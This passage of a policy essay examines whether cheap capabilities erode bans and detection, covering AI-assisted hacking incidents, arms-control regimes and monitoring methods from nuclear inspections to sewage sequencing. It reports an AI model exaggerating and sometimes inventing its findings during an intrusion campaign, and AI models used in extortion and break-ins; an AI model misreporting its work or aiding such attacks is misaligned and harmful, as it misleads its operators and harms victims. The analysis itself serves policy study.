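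Unlike Libya with its crates, a cartel that buys a drone needs little organisation, because the manufacturer has already made the product work for ordinary customers. Practice is also quick. Someone can crash a drone and try again the same afternoon, whereas a failed step in biology can set work back by weeks or months. Low prices probably widen use most where the hard part comes ready-made and people can quickly try again after a mistake.

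AI-assisted hacking shares some of these features. Official counts are scarce, and most figures come from companies that detected misuse of their own products or attacks on their customers.

- In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them.
- In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.
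- In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking actor with limited skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks.

The second group probably had the skills already, so AI mainly saved it labour. The group also had to check the AI's work, because the AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to verify the account. The Amazon case is the clearest sign of wider access, since an unskilled attacker reached hundreds of targets. But those devices were badly secured, and the attacker moved on from well-defended systems, as the zero-day model predicts.

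No single one of these breaches was disastrous, and society has coped with them so far. The capabilities that have spread furthest do limited harm with each use.

### Attempts nobody recorded

The historical record has some large gaps. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and continued its programme in secret. Western intelligence services missed most of Iraq's nuclear project until after the Gulf War. Japanese police collected samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

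A successful mass attack would be hard to hide, but a failed one may leave no trace, so we can be fairly certain of the number of past successes but not of past attempts. If there were ten times as many attempts as anyone knows of, q in the basic model is ten times higher than it looks, and each attempt was ten times less likely to succeed. These errors cancel in an estimate of past breaches, but not if tools improve, because better tools might have turned any of the hidden failures into a success.

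There are also very few known cases. Neither of Bleek's two non-state cases caused mass deaths, but after two failures in two attempts, the chance of success could be as high as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten failures in ten attempts would lower that limit to 26 per cent. Even this calculation overstates how much can be learned from the two cases, because it assumes they had the same chance of success, and they were very different.

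None of the sects and states described here had modern AI. An AI system might have given Aum's biologist better advice, or let a secret programme manage with fewer people and so fewer barriers to sharing information. It would have done less about subordinates' fear of reporting bad news, which is how the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whose work Eden describes, explains the failures of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes. Most of these obstacles arise inside organisations, so we can infer little from them about one trained person working with a capable model. The closest precedent for that is the anthrax letters.

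## The record of bans whose object became cheap

A ban is better tested when people could easily get the forbidden thing than when a weapons programme collapses through bad management. The table compares nine restraint regimes by whether the forbidden thing became cheaper, whether the ban held, and what best explains the result. A ban counts as holding if few or none of the actors able to break it did so.

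| Regime and starting year | Did the cost fall? | Position in late 2026 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (treaty, 1970) | Yes for enrichment, less clearly for a whole programme | Mostly held: nine states have them | Alliances and pressure; most able states don't want a bomb |
| Chemical weapons (treaty, 1997; use in war banned since 1925) | Cheap for a century | Mostly held, with serious breaches, above all by Syria | Limited military use, good substitutes, stigma |
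| Blinding lasers (treaty, 1998) | Yes, steeply | Held | Little military use, good substitutes |
| Human reproductive cloning (national laws; European treaty, 2001) | Yes for animals | Held: no confirmed birth | Danger to the child, little demand |
| Heritable genome editing (national laws; European treaty, 1999) | Yes | One known breach; companies now preparing | Criminal law and professional norms |
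| Armed drones (export rules, 1987) | Yes | Failed to stop the spread | High military use, sellers outside the rules |
| Anti-personnel mines (treaty, 1999) | Cheap throughout | Weakened: five states left, 162 remain | Fear of Russia |
| Stratospheric geoengineering (non-binding decision, 2010) | Already affordable for many states | No large-scale use known | Shared benefits, individual blame |
| Mirror life (scientists' appeal, 2024) | Still costly | Nobody is known to have made it | Too early to tell |

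### Mines

Under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years they too largely avoided using these mines.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Their exits, the first in the treaty's history, took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine is still a member but claims to have suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say it cannot do. The campaigners' yearly monitoring report, summarised in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), found that Ukraine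 is making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

Mines had been cheap all along, and if anything they cost more when Finland and Poland went back to them. In the 1990s the usual estimate was $3 to $30 each. Finland now plans to buy a million for about €100 million, or €100 each, though that sum may cover more than the mines themselves (Helsinki Times, *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*). Poland announced plans for 14.7 million mines within days of leaving the mine ban treaty (ABC Color, *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona*, 2026).

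The pattern of exits also counts against price as the explanation. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* puts the treaty's membership at 166 before the withdrawals. Eight of those members share a land border with Russia, counting its exclave of Kaliningrad. Five of the eight left, Ukraine claims to have suspended its participation, and Norway and Belarus stayed. None of the other 158 left. All the members could buy mines cheaply, so cheapness can't explain why only Russia's neighbours left. In the basic model's terms, N stayed the same and q jumped for a few actors.

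*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the most important factor was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Politics in Finland and the United States also played a part, as did Finland's population and economy. Cost may therefore have mattered indirectly, since a country with a 1,340-kilometre border and a limited supply of young conscripts may see mines as a cheap replacement for soldiers.

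Danger alone does not explain the exits either, since Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026 during a conflict. The five exits were lawful, because the treaty lets members leave on six months' notice unless they are at war. The basic model counts only violations, so it leaves out bans that end through lawful withdrawal. A treaty can have very few violations for decades and then lose the members that find they need the weapon.

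### Chemical weapons, lasers and cloning

Any industrial country has been able to make chemical weapons since the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping them. Nearly every state has joined, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Syria's government killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back and used gas again. The government that replaced it in late 2024 has agreed to help inspectors find the rest. The United States and several European governments accuse Russia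 of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare chemical with nuclear weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet states have come much closer to abolishing chemical ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically. They conclude that arms control is "most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable". Gas is hard to aim, and trained troops can protect themselves from it. Even in Syria, gas probably caused fewer than 1 per cent of the war's deaths.

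They also emphasise fear of retaliation in kind, citing a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The Syrian and Iraqi governments may have broken the ban on chemical weapons because the Syrian rebels and Kurdish villagers they attacked had no gas to retaliate with.

Two governments used gas on a large scale in 45 years. That record is tolerable only because a gas attack rarely kills more than a few thousand people.

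The ban on blinding lasers is younger, and no state is known to have broken it. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. According to Lamberth and Scharre, basing the rule on intended use meant negotiators didn't have to predict how the technology would develop. Lasers have since become very cheap, and anyone can buy a hand-held one that can damage an eye. American pilots reported more than 13,000 incidents of people shining lasers at aircraft in 2023. Armies still haven't adopted blinding weapons, presumably because they would gain little. They can legally use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors, and a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him.

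Cloning people for reproduction is illegal in many countries, though not under American federal law. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and cloned monkeys in 2018. A company will now clone a pet dog for around $50,000, so cost would not stop a rich person. Several people have claimed that a cloned child exists, but nobody has shown it. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and a doctor who tried to clone a person would risk prison for a client who could have a child by other means.

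### Drones and edited embryos

Armed drones are the best evidence that falling costs undermine restraint. In 1987, seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft. Its members, now 35, normally refuse to export any system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Around 2010, hardly any countries besides the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, but several dozen had them by the mid-2020s.

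Price was part of the reason. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 costs roughly $5 million, a fraction of the price of the American Reaper, and it carries much less than 500 kilograms, so Turkey could sell it widely while remaining a member. China, which is not a member, sold larger drones to countries the United States had turned away. The United States then reinterpreted the rules in 2020 and 2025 so it could sell more of its own. The rules never covered small drones sold in ordinary shops.

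The same export rules seem to have worked better for ballistic missiles, which remain hard to build. Lamberth and Scharre count the regime among the informal agreements that have had some success. Drones, the cheaper technology, spread much faster under the same rules and with the same members. This is about as close as the record comes to a controlled comparison, but it isn't a clean one, because drones are also useful to many more armies and have a large civilian market.

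The regime also shows the weakness of agreements among sellers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that export controls are easy to set up because the countries they exclude don't have to consent. But firms in the member countries lose sales, so they and their governments will press for looser rules, especially as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with a weaker arrangement.

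Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. Many countries forbid it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child followed, and a court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. The tool he used, CRISPR, dates only from 2012 and made editing a gene far cheaper.

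CRISPR's low price helps to explain how one scientist could produce gene-edited babies with a small team. Thousands of laboratories use the tool, but nobody else has publicly reported such a birth since. A birth also requires embryos and a fertility clinic, which did not become much cheaper, and parents willing to take the risk.

Commercial interest has grown since. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, and Manhattan Genomics began pursuing similar aims. Both companies say they intend to establish safety first. That year, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

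Emery-Xu and colleagues think norms among scientists work when experts agree on the aim and neither profit nor national security outweighs the disapproval of colleagues. They expect such norms to fail if a technology would make the first firm to develop it extremely rich. On that view, the new companies threaten the ban more than another fall in the price of editing would. But many scientists object to heritable editing only because it is not yet safe. If it becomes safe and legislatures allow it, the ban will have ended because people changed their minds, not because someone broke it.

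### Costly weapons

Most countries have not built nuclear weapons, even though enrichment has become much cheaper. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine countries have it today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

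Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the priority the great powers gave nonproliferation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. Stopping newcomers suited both because it preserved their advantage. It was also relatively easy to agree on, because a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first did. And it required less intrusion, since watching goods cross borders is easier than watching work inside a rival's laboratories.

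*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* adds that some states hedge by building the technical capability under a legal civilian programme and putting off the decision whether to build a weapon. If a hedging state loses confidence in its allies, it could move quickly, as Poland and Finland did with mines. Restraint has also depended partly on force, most recently the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

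The non-proliferation treaty obliges the five recognised nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and their arsenals are no longer clearly shrinking. The number of deployed warheads worldwide rose from 3,912 to 4,012 in the year to January 2026. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reports that SIPRI expects the long decline in the total number of warheads to reverse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

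Several other bans on costly weapons have failed. In 1907 governments agreed not to bomb "undefended" cities from the air, and separate rules required submarines to warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Both rules broke down in the world wars. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the negotiators misjudged how the weapons would work in practice. Air defences proved weak, so the rule on "undefended" cities gave little protection, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a submarine that surfaced to warn it. An earlier ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, technically complied.

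More recent examples are the American–Soviet treaties on anti-missile defences and on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019. Missile defence costs many billions of dollars, so falling prices had not put it within reach of new actors.

### Substitutes

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for precedents for international limits on AI. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Their list of arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century includes no verified limit of that kind on the major powers. Three treaties look like exceptions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that they are not.

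- **Biological weapons (1972).** Nuclear weapons already did the job better, and British analysts thought that biological ones would add almost nothing to deterrence. They could also infect the side that used them. A ban had the further attraction for large powers of denying smaller ones a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The signatories thought verification impossible, so the treaty has none, and the Soviet Union violated it.
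- **Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967).** Few people thought that stationing them there would be militarily useful. The treaty limits deployment and not development, and a state could respond quickly if a rival broke it.
- **Anti-missile defences (1972).** The defences of the time would have cost a great deal without changing the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

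Most of the nine regimes fit this explanation. Armies can use explosives instead of gas and rifles instead of blinding lasers, and infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment. Drones have no good substitute at the same price. Finland's government once thought it could do without mines but later decided it couldn't.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the hardest case for the explanation, because it includes inspections of the chemical industry and required the United States and Russia to give up enormous stocks. But by the 1990s neither country expected to need gas, so the convention doesn't refute the finding.

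The explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, since someone can always say that a weapon powers gave up wasn't very useful. The British assessment of biological weapons is more convincing evidence because analysts made it before the ban. Few technologies are also clearly both powerful and irreplaceable. If there have been only five and states gave up none of them, the true success rate of bans on such technologies could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

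The finding also concerns which technologies major powers will give up, whereas the five-step argument is about newcomers. The two may be connected, because leading states that keep a technology will go on improving and producing it, and under Wright's law production lowers the cost for everyone who comes later. A non-proliferation regime that lets these states keep the technology may therefore contribute to the falling costs that make the regime harder to enforce.

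### Stigma and visibility

Disgust at a weapon affects behaviour. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped bring about the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre think the campaign against mines made it easier to ban cluster munitions. They also find that complete bans hold better in war than rules that allow some uses, because everyone can tell when somebody has broken a complete ban.

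The mine treaty was cited as a success in 2023. Two years later five members were leaving, and campaigners could not persuade them to stay. The stigma against mines had held for a generation among states that didn't think they needed the weapon, and it still seems to hold for most of the 162 members. Stigma may therefore raise the level of threat at which a government abandons a ban, but a government may still leave if the threat is great enough.

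Visible violations are easier to stop only if other states are willing to punish them. The Soviet biological programme continued for about two decades partly because it was secret, and exposure forced Syria to surrender most of its declared chemicals. But visibility has not stopped Ukraine's mines or Turkey's drones. Few governments want to punish a country for defending itself against invasion.

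### Two bans that nobody has seriously tested

Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first 15 years, which dozens of governments and a few companies could afford. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed that, except in small experiments, nobody should carry out geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until its risks were better understood. The decision isn't binding, and the United States isn't a party to the convention.

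No government is known to have tried solar geoengineering on a large scale. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons there carrying sulphur dioxide, in quantities far too small to affect the climate. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

Solar geoengineering is cheap enough that one country could act for the whole world, but it would have reasons not to. It would pay for a benefit that everyone shares, and others could blame it for any drought or flood that followed. It would also have to keep going for decades, because the warming would return quickly if it stopped. Estimates of the price of aircraft and fuel leave out these drawbacks. They might still look small to a government facing a deadly heatwave, and in that respect the restraint on geoengineering resembles the mine treaty before 2022.

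Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating it, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought making such bacteria was at least a decade away and would take a major effort, and they urged researchers not to try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

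States can probably agree on restraint more easily early on. Lamberth and Scharre note that they have banned several weapons in advance, perhaps because no army yet depended on them. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the risk that rules written early will not match the dangers that appear later. The most famous precedent is mixed. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the following year, but scientists were also the keenest to end the pause.

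So far only a few laboratories have the skills to work towards mirror life, and most of them have agreed to stop. If the cost falls a great deal, people who never signed the agreement will have to follow it too. The agreement has held for two years, but nobody can make mirror life yet, so this is almost no evidence of whether it would hold then.

### Cheapness on both sides of the record

Bans on cheap things have mostly held and several on costly things have failed, the reverse of what we would expect if cheapness destroyed bans. Seven of the nine regimes cover something that many states or rich individuals can already afford. Of these seven, drones spread despite the rules and the mine treaty lost five members. The bans on chemical weapons and edited embryos have been breached, but such breaches remain exceptional, and the other three regimes have no known serious breach. Among costly weapons,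 the limits on nuclear weapons have mostly held, while the rules on bombing, submarines and missile defence failed.

A low price is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban to fail. This is consistent with the five-step argument, in which a falling cost only increases the number of capable actors. But it suggests that the chance of an attempt varies more from case to case than the argument implies and can change quickly, as with mines, where one war mattered more than decades of low prices.

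The record is biased in favour of bans. Governments mostly agree to give up things they don't badly want, so some of the successes were easy cases. A ban on something cheap, powerful and irreplaceable would probably do worse than the average of these nine.

These bans also mainly restrain governments, which have allies, trade and territory to lose. Hostile individuals have much less at stake. Few states have used poison gas over the past century, but that is a poor guide to what individuals would do with a weapon they could make at home.

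Finally, the histories are short. The nine regimes have together operated for about 235 years, counting from the years in the table and stopping for drones in 2011, when exports were taking off. If drones are the only failure and every regime has the same constant failure rate, the 95 per cent range for that rate is once in 42 years to once in about 9,000 years, which puts the chance that such a ban would last a century between 9 and 99 per cent. If the mine treaty counts as a second failure, the range becomes once in 33 years to once in about 970 years. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the regimes differ from one another and their failure rates may rise as costs fall.

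## Detection and surveillance: whether they keep up with cheap offence

Most of the bans in the last section restrain governments. There are only about 200 governments, and they watch one another. When companies and private citizens can also acquire a capability, the authorities have to find a few violators among many people, and they can stop only the attempts they notice in time.

The cost of detection depends on what the authorities watch. An inspectorate pays for each site it visits, a police force for each person it follows, and a bank for each payment it checks. If the authorities watched every capable actor in the illustrative example, the cost per person would have to halve every 20 months to keep the total budget constant. Some kinds of detection avoid this problem. A gas spreads through the atmosphere, so the same measuring stations can pick up the emissions of one hidden factory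 or a hundred.

Bostrom adds that it matters how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the authorities can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit.

### Nuclear inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors check operating records, seal containers and install cameras. The agency spends roughly €150 million a year to cover about 1,300 sites. The cost is low because few organisations handle nuclear material.

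For decades, IAEA inspectors concentrated on what governments had declared. They mostly missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq until 1991, and North Korea's declarations soon afterwards showed how hard it was to tell whether a list of sites was complete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that consent to it. Inspectors also began testing dust wiped from surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

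*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, lists four secret nuclear programmes that came to light from 1991 onwards: Iraq's; Iran's, in 2002; Syria's, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007; and North Korea's restarted one. The number of programmes that went undetected is unknown. Inspectors had help finding most of the four. For example, an Iranian opposition group made Iran's sites public, and Israeli intelligence found the Syrian reactor.

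Inspectors look mainly for the production of fissile material, because assembling a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. This approach worked better for the diffusion plants of the 1940s than it does for centrifuges. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily, and thermal sensors can detect a reactor's heat. Software that searches the images still performs poorly when a government disguises a site.

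### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a model. Their index is the difference between a proliferator's ability to evade detection, P, and the world's ability to detect, D:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, so detection starts 30 points ahead. Evasion then grows along an S-curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

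P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to invest after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. In the baseline it rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Even the best-hidden programme faces a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The chance of detection falls steeply, from 98 per cent when evasion is ten points behind to 12 per cent when it is ten points ahead. The paper also prints a simpler version of the formula with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since that version would make detection more likely when evasion is ahead.

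Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year, or one attempt every 20 years on average. They compare three speeds of evasion, with and without a crash programme that makes detection more precise and raises it by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The table gives their results and the year in which evasion overtakes detection, which follows from their formulas.

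| Scenario | Early doubling time of evasion | Evasion takes the lead | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | Lead with crash programme | Undetected attempts with crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | year 6.3 | 0.17 | year 10.3 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | year 4.4 | 0.26 | year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | year 1.1 | 0.40 | year 1.4 | 0.39 |

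Because the detection curve is so steep, the expected number of undetected programmes is almost exactly 0.045 (0.05 attempts a year times a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice) times the number of years in which evasion leads. A crash programme reduces that number in proportion to how long it postpones the crossover, which is almost four years in the limited scenario and about four months in the transformative one. If better odds also tempt more countries to try, the crash programme lowers the expected number in the transformative scenario from 1.44 to 0.90, which still leaves a 59 per cent chance of at least one undetected programme.

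None of the inputs is a measurement, and the two researchers call the index a heuristic rather than a forecast. Some of the pessimism comes from the model's assumptions. Evasion can reach 120 while detection never passes 82, even with the crash programme, so evasion always overtakes detection if the model runs long enough. In the most favourable case in the table, this happens about four months after the ten years end. The result would change if detection kept improving or evasion had a lower ceiling.

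The paper's advice about timing depends less on these numbers. When evasion grows quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. The paper also recommends raising the minimum chance of detection, for instance by sampling the environment more widely. It claims that raising the minimum from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent.

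AI may be easier to inspect than a centrifuge programme. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which AI agreements countries could check. They judge that nobody could verify rules for computing in data centres today, but that about five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Verification would require special hardware in the data centres and a jointly checked facility that could run tests without exposing secrets. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so the scheme has to cover small sites too. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, since few armies would let a rival examine their weapons.

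### Measuring the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, CFC-11, was once common in foam and refrigeration, and its production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012.

Old foam and refrigerators leak CFCs for decades, so the rise did not by itself prove that anyone had broken the ban. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* compared the measurements with a model of these leaks. The leaks could account for emissions up to 2013 but not for the increase that followed, and adding unreported production to the model accounted for the difference. Other researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government had begun a campaign against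 illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

The air-monitoring stations that detected a rise in emissions of an ozone-depleting gas are the best example of detection that stays cheap as violators multiply. They didn't need to know who might be cheating, and violators couldn't stop the gas from mixing into the air. But the rise went undetected for about six years, which was tolerable only because ozone damage builds up slowly.

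The method works for other gases, too. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated that controls in China and India should have cut HFC-23 emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but air measurements showed an increase. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* found that Chinese emissions of dichloromethane, which is unregulated, rose from 231,000 to 628,000 tonnes a year between 2011 and 2019, enough to explain the whole global rise.

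The main weakness of detection is limited coverage. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that the regions with sensitive enough measurements produce only around 30 per cent of global emissions of that gas. Emissions in those regions appeared to fall while the global total rose, and the researchers could not find the source of the increase.

Nuclear tests also leave signals that nobody can hide completely. The test-ban organisation combines seismic, underwater, sound and radioactivity sensors, and aims to detect at least 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions. However, these sensors can detect a bomb only after a country has built and tested it.

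### Reading sewage

Sampling sewage can detect infections roughly as sampling air detects gases, because one sample contains traces from thousands of people. Laboratories usually test sewage for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it could in principle reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that reanalysed the laboratory trial of novices, is among the groups trying this in American cities.

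Detection is difficult because the pathogen may make up only a tiny share of the material. *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance* found that the common gut bacterium *E. coli* made up about 1 per cent of the sequences in each sample. The fungus *Candida auris* made up between one in ten million and one in a million, and appeared in only 2 per cent of the samples from one set. Respiratory viruses would worry a biosecurity agency most. According to *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance*, they are harder to find than gut bacteria because infected people shed less of them into sewers.

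Sensitivity also varies from day to day. For *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, researchers released known amounts of a bacterium into a city's sewers on two days, one week apart. They detected it both times, but the method was three to four times as sensitive on the second day.

Most published sequencing costs are for testing individual patients. In *Clinical Metagenomics Is Increasingly Accurate and Affordable to Detect Enteric Bacterial Pathogens*, the sequencing materials needed to find 90 per cent of infections cost 124 to 519 Canadian dollars per stool sample, compared with 25 dollars for a standard test for four common bacteria. Testing everyone in a city this way would be far too expensive, but sewage monitoring avoids this by testing many people's waste together. *A narrative review of wastewater surveillance* describes the method as quick and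 economical, but notes that poorer countries are less able to afford the sequencing.

A rough calculation shows how much earlier cheaper sequencing could detect an outbreak. Suppose a laboratory needs ten matching sequences of 300 bases each to notice a pathogen, and pays the $0.01 per million bases mentioned earlier. If one sequence in ten million comes from the pathogen, a sample costs about $300 to sequence. At one in a billion, it costs $30,000, or about $11 million a year for daily samples at one site. If sequencing became ten times cheaper, the laboratory could detect the pathogen at a tenth of the concentration for the same money. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, that means detecting it about ten days earlier.

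Each further tenfold fall in the price of sequencing brings detection forward by at most another ten days, and it doesn't shorten the time from infection to shedding or the delays in transport and analysis. Detecting an unknown pathogen would also take more data, since there is no reference sequence to match it against. Sewage monitoring does not prevent a release, but detecting one ten days earlier could greatly reduce the number of people who fall ill.

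### When monitoring only makes more work

Detecting violations through records and transactions is getting cheaper as agencies adopt AI. ACUS (2024), a federal body that studies how American agencies work, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and that the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with software to choose which facilities to inspect.

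More detection doesn't always reduce harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its conduct, which the regulator must then detect from scratch. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning. AI monitoring can end the redesigning, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below it, extra monitoring may produce more cases without reducing harm.

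Suppose, as a simplified example, that a violation earns a firm $100,000 a month and each new version costs $200,000, including the expected fine. Redesigning is profitable as long as the regulator takes more than two months to catch each version. If the regulator cuts that time from twelve months to four, it handles three cases a year instead of one, but the violation continues all year. If it cuts the time to less than two months, the firm gives up after the first case. If AI then lowers the cost of a new version to $50,000, the regulator has to catch each version within about two weeks to make the firm stop.

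Jin and colleagues also find that when people must review what the software flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A companion article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. The same could apply to cyberattacks, where an intruder can alter a tool each time defenders learn to recognise it. The model fits weapons less well, because a firm's violation does damage gradually, while a successful attack might do all its damage at once.

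*Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, monitoring also produces data, and the incentive to gather that data keeps monitors vigilant, which lowers the rate of violations and restores deterrence. But deterrence has little effect on the remaining hostile actors.

### Watching everyone

For capabilities that leave no trace in air or sewage and need no special site, near-total control would mean watching people. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone.

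He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world output. That is about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. He thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, but he does not show how the cost would fall that far. He also thinks the system would need effective global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could defeat its purpose if one pathogen could kill billions.

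False alarms are a serious problem for surveillance because the people it looks for are so rare. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the hostile residual, which makes 8,000 people. If all of them were preparing an attack, and a system judged everyone once with 99 per cent accuracy for plotters and innocent people alike, it would correctly flag about 7,920 plotters and wrongly flag about 80 million innocent people.

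| | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 7,920 | 80 | 80 million | about 10,100 |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 7,841 | 159 | 800,000 | about 100 |

Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Two independent tests would just about meet that standard, but they would miss twice as many plotters as a single test. In the "easy nukes" scenario, where it might take hundreds of attackers to ruin civilisation, missing 159 plotters would be dangerous but perhaps survivable. If a single attacker could ruin civilisation, a system that caught 98 per cent of plotters would be useless.

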